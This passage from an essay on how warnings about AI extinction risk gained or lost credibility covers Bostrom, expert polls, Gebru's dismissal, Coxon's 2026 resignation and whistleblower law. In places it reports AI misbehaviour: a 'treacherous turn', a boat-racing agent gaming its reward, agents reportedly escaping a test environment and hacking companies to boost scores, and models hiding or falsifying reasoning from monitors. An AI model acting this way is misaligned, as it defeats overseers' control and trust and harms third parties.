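From about 2000, warnings about AI risk came mainly from people who had never built a notable AI system. Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI, then concluded that such AI would be dangerous by default. Bostrom worked at the University of Oxford. Both had read Eric Drexler's work on molecular machines, and both wrote about the possible dangers of a technology long before anyone could build it.

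Nick Bostrom supplied much of the subject's vocabulary. He defined "existential risk" in a 2002 paper and later named the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine kind. He also developed the idea of instrumental convergence, an earlier form of which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out in 2008. *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas with Good's intelligence explosion. It also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops when it no longer has to.

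Bostrom and Yudkowsky lacked evidence that engineers' methods would produce machines of this kind. OpenAI researchers supplied one small demonstration in December 2016, when they trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the agent maximized the measure it was given at the expense of the intended goal. It circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, crashing and catching fire, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

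In a 2022 paper cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon also objected that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. An intelligence explosion requires general intelligence, which would presumably include the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis requires only skill at achieving whatever goals one has. A defender can reply that a machine might be able to question its goals and still have no reason to change them.

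Many practitioners were unmoved by such warnings. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His remark is an argument about timing, though people often repeat it as an expert's put-down of amateurs. The argument is persuasive if superintelligence is centuries away, but much less so if it might arrive before anybody has solved the control problem.

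In 2014, after Bostrom's book came out, Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat." Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told people to ignore Musk's fears because Musk was no computer scientist, according to the headline of a ZDNet report cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. By 2023 Schmidt was describing AI as an existential risk himself. Musk's credentials had not changed, so either Schmidt's original objection was weak or he had learned something that mattered more.

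### The search for worried experts

People who took the risk seriously responded to such objections by looking for better-qualified speakers. The most important was Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. In 2014 he began arguing publicly that the field should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, because people cannot specify their objectives correctly, a point he credited to Wiener. Critics could no longer say that nobody who understood AI was worried, although Russell was still an outside academic.

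In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, brought academics, company researchers and writers together in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Russell, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and LeCun, who has never accepted that AI is likely to cause extinction. LeCun could sign because the letter did not mention extinction and said only that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is hard to oppose. The signatures showed that safety research had become respectable, but they did not show how many signatories shared Bostrom's fears.

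The warning also led to action. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and that summer it funded 37 projects. In December Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI, which promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Altman had written in February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Outsiders' arguments had thus reached people who could act on them, some of whom responded by starting another AI laboratory. The speakers' credentials were only part of the reason for the change. Neural networks had also made rapid progress since 2012 on problems that earlier programs had failed to solve.

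In May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander addressed the credentials objection in a post called "AI Researchers on AI Risk". He recalled that critics had first asked for anyone respectable who believed the warning, then for real AI experts once Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking spoke up. The post quoted about a dozen such experts, starting with Russell and going back to Turing and Good. One was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 had called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Legg was a technical insider, but his remark had reached few people outside a specialist website.

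Alexander's list refuted the claim that no expert was worried, but it couldn't show how common the worry was, because he had looked for people who shared it. A sceptic could have compiled an equally distinguished list of researchers who thought the risk was negligible. Some of the experts on Alexander's list were also not independent of the outsiders. Legg and Omohundro, for example, had both spoken at conferences run by Yudkowsky's institute.

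### The 2016 poll

Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to know what experts in general thought. In March 2016 he had a one-question survey sent to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which awards fellowships to researchers with long records of achievement. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty answered, including Hinton.

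| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0 per cent |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5 per cent |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5 per cent |
| Never | 20 | 25 per cent |

Etzioni combined the last two rows and reported in MIT Technology Review that 92.5 per cent of respondents saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline made the stronger claim that the experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. Etzioni also quoted one fellow who called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and said his institute existed to find existential threats. It is reasonable to suspect Bostrom of bias on those grounds, but the comment does not address his argument.

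Etzioni also criticised the evidence in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom and Müller had collected 170 survey answers from four groups, and 115 came from people who attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI. Such people are more likely than most researchers to think that human-level AI is coming. Only 29 answers came from a group of the most-cited researchers.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November, under the headline "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They mainly objected that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about when superintelligence would arrive, although Bostrom's argument did not require it to be near. Bostrom and Müller, by contrast, had asked about the consequences, and more than half of their respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that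 human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

Russell and Dafoe had the stronger argument in this exchange. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years and thought it would probably kill everyone would have been among Etzioni's 92.5 per cent. The same poll found that three-quarters of respondents expected superintelligence eventually. But Etzioni was right that Bostrom's sample was poor, and right to ask a group not selected for its interest in the subject. The larger surveys of conference authors that Grace and colleagues began that year both sampled ordinary researchers and asked them about catastrophe.

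Both sides treated expertise in AI as the relevant qualification, though they were arguing about a forecast. The fellows had no record of accurately predicting when machines would reach human abilities, and the founders of their field had predicted this badly. Hinton later drastically shortened his own forecast. The poll, like the later surveys, reached mostly academics, so it could not show what insiders thought.

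### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research team on the ethics of AI, were insiders who warned about harm that AI was already doing. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, tested three commercial programs that judged a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Outsiders could repeat the test, and companies improved their products.

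In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender wrote a paper with colleagues about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned that such models absorb prejudice from the internet, use a lot of energy, and produce text so fluent that readers assume the models understand it. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet them. In December the company ended her employment immediately. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation.

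Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standards. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had told colleagues to stop working on its diversity programmes, which she said achieved nothing. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

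More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter in Gebru's support, members of Congress asked the company for an explanation, and the paper became one of the best known in its field. Many people noticed and endorsed the warning, but Google, the one organisation that could have acted on it immediately, kept building larger models.

### Prejudice or a different message

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice is one way to describe what may have gone wrong. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she defines it as prejudice leading a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. One of her examples is Marge Sherwood in the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, who rightly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé. The fiancé's father tells her that there is female intuition, and then there are facts. In Bayesian terms, he gives her evidence too low a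 likelihood ratio because she is a woman.

Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice excludes honest mistakes. If Samuel underrated Wiener's argument because he misunderstood it, Wiener did not suffer this injustice. Doubting a speaker because the speaker's evidence is weak is not an injustice either. Showing that Gebru and Mitchell suffered testimonial injustice would require evidence that listeners doubted them because of who they are.

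Gebru is a Black woman, and she and many supporters believe her sex and race shaped how Google treated her. Some experiments make this plausible. In 2012 Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues sent 127 American science professors the same application for a laboratory manager's job, under either a man's or a woman's name. The professors rated the man as more competent and offered him about $3,700 more a year. But in a 2015 study by Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci, professors choosing between equally qualified candidates for hypothetical academic posts preferred women two to one. Prejudice against women in science is real in some settings, but neither study shows what happened at Google.

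The rival explanation is that Gebru and Mitchell's warning differed from Russell's and Bostrom's. They criticised a technology that Google was already using in its search engine, and Gebru also accused the company of failing its minority staff. A warning about a hypothetical superintelligence does a company no harm today. Listeners may also think that extinction matters more than prejudiced software. Hinton drew this distinction when he was later asked about Gebru's concerns.

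The earlier cases lend this explanation some support. Wiener, Weizenbaum and Yudkowsky were white men, and many experts dismissed them. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a white male engineer at Google, told the press that one of its chatbots was sentient, and Google fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. His case shows that Google could also fire a man who embarrassed it in public, though the comparison is imperfect because he published private conversations and few experts thought he was right.

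Prejudice and content are hard to separate, because prejudice can affect which harms seem serious. When software fails mainly on darker-skinned women, people it works for may see only a minor defect, and the researchers most likely to notice the failure may be those it affects. If listeners discount the warning because the defect seems minor to them, both its content and prejudice explain their reaction. A fairer test would give readers the same paper on language models under names that suggest authors of different sexes and races, then repeat this with a paper on extinction. If the names made a difference to both papers, prejudice against the writers would be the more likely cause. If readers took the extinction paper more seriously whatever names were on it, the subject would matter more, though researchers would still have to ask the readers why.

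## Insider warnings from 2023 to 2026

In a 2022 talk, Evan Hubinger guessed that an AI system would kill people if it thought it could. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed. When he posted a similar view in September 2026, the post drew 41 million views within two days, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). In the years between, several researchers issued public warnings as they left AI companies, and the size of their audiences had little to do with their seniority or knowledge.

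### Hinton, Bengio and the statement on extinction

Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought general AI, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, was decades away. He had worked there for ten years, but he reported no secret discovery and wrote that the company had acted very responsibly. ChatGPT was five months old. As Lichtenberg points out, most people were still astonished by AI and not yet angry about it, so Hinton's warning had to persuade on its own merits.

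The same spring, Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who had shared computing's highest award with Hinton and LeCun, shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or even centuries to between 5 and 20 years. In March he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months.

Bengio did not work at an AI company, yet he reached much the same view as Hinton within months. This suggests that the systems released by 2023 were enough to cause alarm, and that inside access added little. The two men have discussed such questions for decades, so their warnings were not fully independent, but neither was a lifelong pessimist.

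Both then signed the one-sentence statement of 30 May. The Center for AI Safety listed them first and described each as a professor. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic came next, and further down were Stuart Russell, a congressman, Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Mixing professors with chief executives made the statement more impressive, but it also means that nobody can tell from the statement's success which of them the public found convincing.

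### Two resignations and a bestseller

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI far more capable than people. Both left in May 2024. In a post that drew 6.1 million views, Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Six months earlier, OpenAI's directors had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then taken him back. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw the departures as part of the same internal quarrel.

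The most prominent outsiders' warning of the period was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a bestseller published in September 2025. Marcus (2026) reports in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that the New York Times dismissed it as something like Scientology. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, thought the book worked as a call to arms but found its account of how machines would exterminate humanity unconvincing.

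Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a programme of the University of Texas, felt qualified to assess only the book's claims about how often people in authority have played down disasters such as Chernobyl. Readers who cannot judge the technical chapters themselves could benefit from the testimony of someone who builds the systems. The book shows that outsiders could still win a large audience in 2025, but that their lack of access hurt them with such readers.

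Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning in a post that "the world is in peril". He planned to study poetry. At most about 1 million people saw the post in its first 48 hours, and Newton remembers it causing "a minor stir".

### The letter and Coxon's resignation

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic also announced that its models had broken out of tests, that the two companies' announcements came about a week apart, and that both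 paused some evaluations. Anthropic's models had compromised at least three organisations.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms. The letter had 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August.

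The letter was milder than its reception suggested. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a statement of support from OpenAI itself. Signing a letter that one's employer welcomes takes no personal sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of conviction. The number of signatures also does not show what share of the relevant staff are worried, because Google and Meta employ well over 100,000 people, most of whom have nothing to do with advanced AI.

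Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in a seven-post thread. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior colleagues admitted their fear in private but toned it down for the press.

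The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake. He said it was no match for the pressure of the race, in which each company carries on because it expects its rivals to be worse. He suggested, among other remedies, a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Some critics belittled Coxon's experience. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) includes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had in fact spent four months at Anthropic, after more than two years at OpenAI. Marcus considers the extinction scenario a fantasy, but he defends Coxon against this criticism. He says Coxon was in a good position to report what people at the two companies think, but that his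 work gave him no special knowledge of how a conflict between humans and machines would go.

Coxon's fear of extinction also began long before he had any inside access. He came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), so to that extent he was passing on an outsider's argument. But the same article quotes a former colleague who called him a "normal researcher", no more vocal about the risks than his peers. If that is right, his departure is more informative than a known campaigner's would be.

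Several colleagues backed Coxon. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing advanced models, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

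These people disagreed on some points. Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly, while Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon also suggested a ban, which went well beyond Amodei's plan to slow development without halting training.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

By November the warnings were about models that already existed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain in tests.

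Mills's sources described two technical problems. First, companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, even if that means bypassing a safety restriction. Second, researchers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models now sometimes hid that reasoning or produced a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought these problems were fixable, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

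Insiders have their clearest advantage over professors in reports like these, and outsiders can check part of them. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the internal models are very capable, whether or not they deceive their monitors.

The remaining accounts are harder to weigh because their sources are anonymous. Unnamed employees don't gain fame by speaking, which removes one bad motive, but listeners also can't see them give anything up. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, but some may not have tested the models, and two dozen people may have heard about the same few incidents from each other. Neither company's reply disputed the central claim. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

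### Comparing three resignations

Leike, Sharma and Coxon all left leading companies with public warnings, and all posted on X.

| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Job | Co-leader of the team on controlling superhuman AI | Member of the safeguards team | Pretraining researcher |
| Main complaint | Products came before safety | "The world is in peril" | Companies are "gambling with our lives" |
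| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | 159 million in about two days, then 169 million |

Insider status can't explain the difference, and neither can seniority or safety expertise, since Coxon had the least of both. The three messages were similar, but only Coxon's said that AI could kill everyone within a few years. That wording may have mattered as much as anything about him.

Views also measure attention poorly, because X can count the same person more than once and most views last seconds. If each of the 169 million views of Coxon's post lasted ten seconds, people spent about 470,000 hours on it. If 100,000 people each read Yudkowsky and Soares's book for six hours, they spent 600,000 hours on it. These durations and the number of readers are illustrative, but they show how a bestseller by two outsiders could receive as much attention as the most famous resignation in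 the industry.

Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts for its first million views, or one for every 200. Coxon's had 164,000 for 169 million, or about one for every 1,000, so his viewers were not unusually keen to share it. Repost rates usually fall as a post spreads beyond people who care about the subject, but the figures still suggest that news coverage and X's own recommendations brought Coxon's post much of its audience.

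### What Coxon gave up

Coxon's post had already passed 115 million views when Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that he had given up his Anthropic shares. At least two-thirds of the post's eventual views therefore came before most people could have known about the sacrifice, so it can't be the main reason the post spread.

The sacrifice may still have made him harder to dismiss once he was famous. Axios contrasts him with researchers who resigned after years of work, presumably with vested shares. Coxon told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

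He kept his OpenAI shares, so he gains if the company's valuation rises. Whether he spoke against that interest depends on how such warnings affect the valuation. He would lose money if they led to a ban, but gain if, as some critics think, frightening talk makes the products look more powerful.

### Colleagues who agreed

The blogger paddo argues in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the post spread because current colleagues confirmed it, whereas the companies had not responded to earlier resignations. Axios likewise judged that Hubinger's support made the warning far more explosive. The time stamps on the two posts are only 83 minutes apart, which fits this account. Amodei's agreement came too late to matter much, since about 94 per cent of the views recorded by 13 September had come by the evening of the 10th.

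But paddo overstates the contrast with earlier cases. When Leike complained about OpenAI on his departure in 2024, Altman, its chief executive, partly confirmed the complaint by replying publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. The complaint still drew only 6.1 million views. In the July letter, more than 1,000 insiders confirmed one another. Pachocki had also published an essay on the dangers of self-improving AI shortly before Coxon resigned, but it had no comparable effect.

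Confirmation may need to be blunt to attract this much attention. Altman conceded that there was work to do, whereas Hubinger said that his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans and that his employer had no plan to prevent it. Most readers had not seen a senior employee say this in public and keep his job, even if they had heard the opinion before.

Hubinger's reply is excellent evidence for Coxon's claim that people who build AI fear it could cause extinction, because Hubinger is one of those people. It is much weaker evidence that the fear is correct. News reports often treated the two claims as one.

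### Stronger AI and the fight over data centres

Circumstances had also changed between February and September. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his account, the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, dried the ground by persuading people outside the industry that AI might concern them.

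This explanation fits the order of events better than most. Sharma spoke five months before OpenAI disclosed the escape, and Coxon spoke seven weeks after. If it is right, the audience responded sensibly, because a real escape is evidence about the danger no matter who describes it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the July letter appeared only a week after the disclosure and reached a much smaller audience than Coxon did.

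Lichtenberg gives more weight to the backlash against data centres. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Somebody angry about electricity bills may be glad to hear an engineer call the industry reckless, even if they have never thought about human extinction.

Sharma, however, resigned just as opinion was turning, and most Americans already opposed data centres when the July letter appeared. X also has a worldwide audience, and many of its users have no data centre nearby. The backlash probably explains politicians' quick response better than it explains the post's 169 million views. X could test this with its own records. If anger over data centres drove the spread, the post should have spread most among users who live near disputed projects.

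### Chance and preparation

Coxon's post spread partly by design. He had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, which appeared 18 minutes before his thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Lambert regards such preparation as normal and thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread as it did. Hinton had also announced his departure through a major newspaper, so press coverage doesn't guarantee this much attention.

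An experiment published in 2006 by the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts shows how much room this leaves for luck. More than 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands on a website and chose which to download. The researchers divided many of them into eight groups and showed them how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. A song could be a hit in one group and fail in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

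Warnings on X probably spread in a similar way, since people there can also see what is already popular. Coxon's clear message and the summer's events may have made a large audience likely, but whether it reached 5 million or 150 million could still have depended on who happened to be online that evening. There are only three resignations to compare, and they differ in several ways, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

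### How an availability cascade works

According to the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, an availability cascade begins when an event or a vivid statement makes a danger easy to imagine. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so some become worried and talk about the danger. Others who know little about the subject take this talk as a sign that the danger is serious, and they repeat what they heard. As the claim spreads, people hear it more often and find it more plausible.

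People's concern for their reputations speeds up the cascade. Once alarm is common, they risk less by voicing it and more by expressing doubt. Journalists and campaigners who want the subject to stay in the news keep reminding people of it. The cascade can continue without anyone checking the original claim.

A simple model of a related process, the information cascade, shows why true and false warnings can both spread. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse a warning. Each starts undecided, investigates privately, gets the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and can see what earlier people chose. If the first two endorse the warning, the third should endorse it too, even if their own investigation suggests it is false, because two findings outweigh one. Everyone afterwards faces the same choice, so later endorsements add no information. If the first two disagree, their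 choices cancel out and the third person starts undecided, as the first did.

In this model, a true warning attracts a crowd of supporters about 84 per cent of the time, and a false one about 16 per cent. The crowd's support therefore has a likelihood ratio of just over 5, whether the crowd is a hundred people or a hundred million. If ten people had investigated independently and all agreed, the ratio would be nearly 4,800. Most people who saw Coxon's post didn't investigate, so the size of his audience is even weaker evidence than the model suggests.

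Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, calls the response of the staff who supported Coxon a "preference cascade", in which people reveal an opinion they already held once others make it safer to do so. Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years, so he was not copying Coxon. His reply and Marks's gave the public new information about opinion inside Anthropic. The millions of views that followed were no further evidence of whether the two men were right.

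## Company records on silence and sincerity

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and then criticised it could lose shares they had already earned. Almost nobody outside the company knew this, so the public could not tell whether a former employee stayed silent because they were unworried or because they had signed a contract. Contracts, private emails, lobbying letters and a share prospectus now make it easier to judge what insiders could say and whether company leaders meant what they said.

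### OpenAI's exit agreements

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published by Vox the week Leike and Sutskever left, Piper (2024) revealed the terms of OpenAI's agreement with departing staff. The agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

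Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for a promise not to criticise them. OpenAI instead threatened to reclaim pay employees had already earned. It also gave people little time to think. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's follow-up story, which describes two cases where the exit documents expired after seven days. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. His refusal was a costly signal, even though he kept the equity in the end.

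Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then found his signature on company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could still have kept employees quiet if they believed it.

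On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was releasing a majority of them from the ban on criticizing it. *OpenAI fallout*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes the objection that a majority is not everyone, and that people still bound by the contract could not say so. The objection is sound, but it is not evidence that OpenAI left anyone out.

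Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also banned criticism, though it had never tied the ban to vested equity. It said it would not enforce the ban against people who raised safety concerns.

### What silence under contract shows

In the earlier example, an insider's silence lowered a listener's estimate of the chance that the danger was real from 10 per cent to about 7. Suppose a contract stops nine in ten of the people who would otherwise have spoken. The chance of a warning falls from 0.30 to 0.03 if the danger is real and from 0.03 to 0.003 if it is not. Silence then lowers the estimate only to 9.8 per cent, so it is very weak evidence that staff are calm. It also isn't evidence of hidden alarm, since people with nothing to report are silent too.

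The contract does not weaken warnings given despite it. In this example, their likelihood ratio is still 10, and it would be higher if the threat deterred attention-seekers more than sincere people. A listener counting the insiders who have warned should compare that number with the number of staff who were free to speak, not with the whole workforce.

Silence should have become only somewhat more informative after OpenAI changed its policy. Current employees still have plenty to lose by speaking, and a duty to keep trade secrets can cover the test results that outsiders most want to see.

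### The Right to Warn letter and the law

Twelve days after OpenAI's message to former staff, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six, including all four current OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

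"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies to accept four principles. They would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested pay. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They would let staff discuss risks in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Companies have most reason to resist the last principle, because an employee could misjudge both the risk and whether the other channels had failed.

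The signatories thought existing law was not enough, because ordinary whistleblower protection mainly covers reports of illegal acts. A company that trains a model its own staff cannot control may not be breaking any law. Lawmakers have since tried several ways to close this gap.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What staff can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened, and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
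| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill from May 2025, which lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it | A failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and breaches of federal law | Regulators, Congress or managers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of the act, which requires makers of the most capable models to manage severe risks | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |

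SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Coxon trained models, so he would probably not have qualified, and the law would not protect anyone for a post on X.

The European directive comes closest to the letter's fourth principle. It protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report, or if the danger is imminent. But most researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, where the directive is unlikely to help them.

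### The charge that fear sells

Even if staff were free to speak, they may have had selfish reasons for what they said. In a Politico poll, 26 per cent of Americans said that AI leaders' warnings are marketing, and there are some serious arguments for that view.

After the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in the magazine Undark that the warning served the signatories' industry, though he believed most of them were sincere. He reasoned that a company can respond to a distant threat at little cost, with white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, while biased software, lost jobs and energy use are expensive to fix. He also thought the warning made AI seem powerful, since a manager who hears that AI could end humanity may conclude that a business without AI will fall behind.

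Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" when they don't intend to fight, though he added that most of the signatories meant well.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for a related problem, in which critics take a company's boasts at face value and present them as dangers. A critic who claims that a firm's software can control people's minds is repeating the firm's own advertising. People can produce criti-hype without being dishonest, and outside academics and philosophers can do so as easily as executives.

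The final part of the charge concerns regulation. Established firms can often afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up cannot, so they may welcome rules that keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to promote such rules.

These arguments explain why a warning might benefit whoever gives it, but they don't show that anyone gave one for that reason. Some of their claims can also be tested, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that headlines about catastrophe distracted people from present harms.

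### Warnings before and after the money

As Alexander pointed out, AI company leaders were warning about AI before they had companies. Altman's warnings also grew quieter as sales rose, when they should have grown louder if they were a sales pitch. In June 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. His 2024 essay on the "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. Amodei, too, published a long and optimistic essay that October, partly to counter his reputation as a pessimist.

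The early warnings are consistent with sincerity, and the later change of tone suggests that both men found gloomy talk bad for business. A cynic could reply that Altman used fear to attract money and talent to OpenAI, then dropped it when he no longer needed it. His early statements can't rule that out, because a founder has a motive to win over donors and recruits even before there is a product.

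Executives at the biggest technology companies provide a better test, because they had even more AI to sell. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that fears of an AI overlord were overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said in 2023 that the technology was no different from a microwave oven. Talk of extinction is evidently not a standard way to sell AI, though it could still suit a smaller company whose brand depends on a reputation for caution, as Anthropic's does.

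Some harsh critics of the companies reject the idea that the warnings are a sales tactic. Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing the most dangerous kind of AI agent with almost no effect on their expected revenue. Newport guesses that they continue because they believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it, which would make their warnings sincere.

### Emails the public was not meant to see

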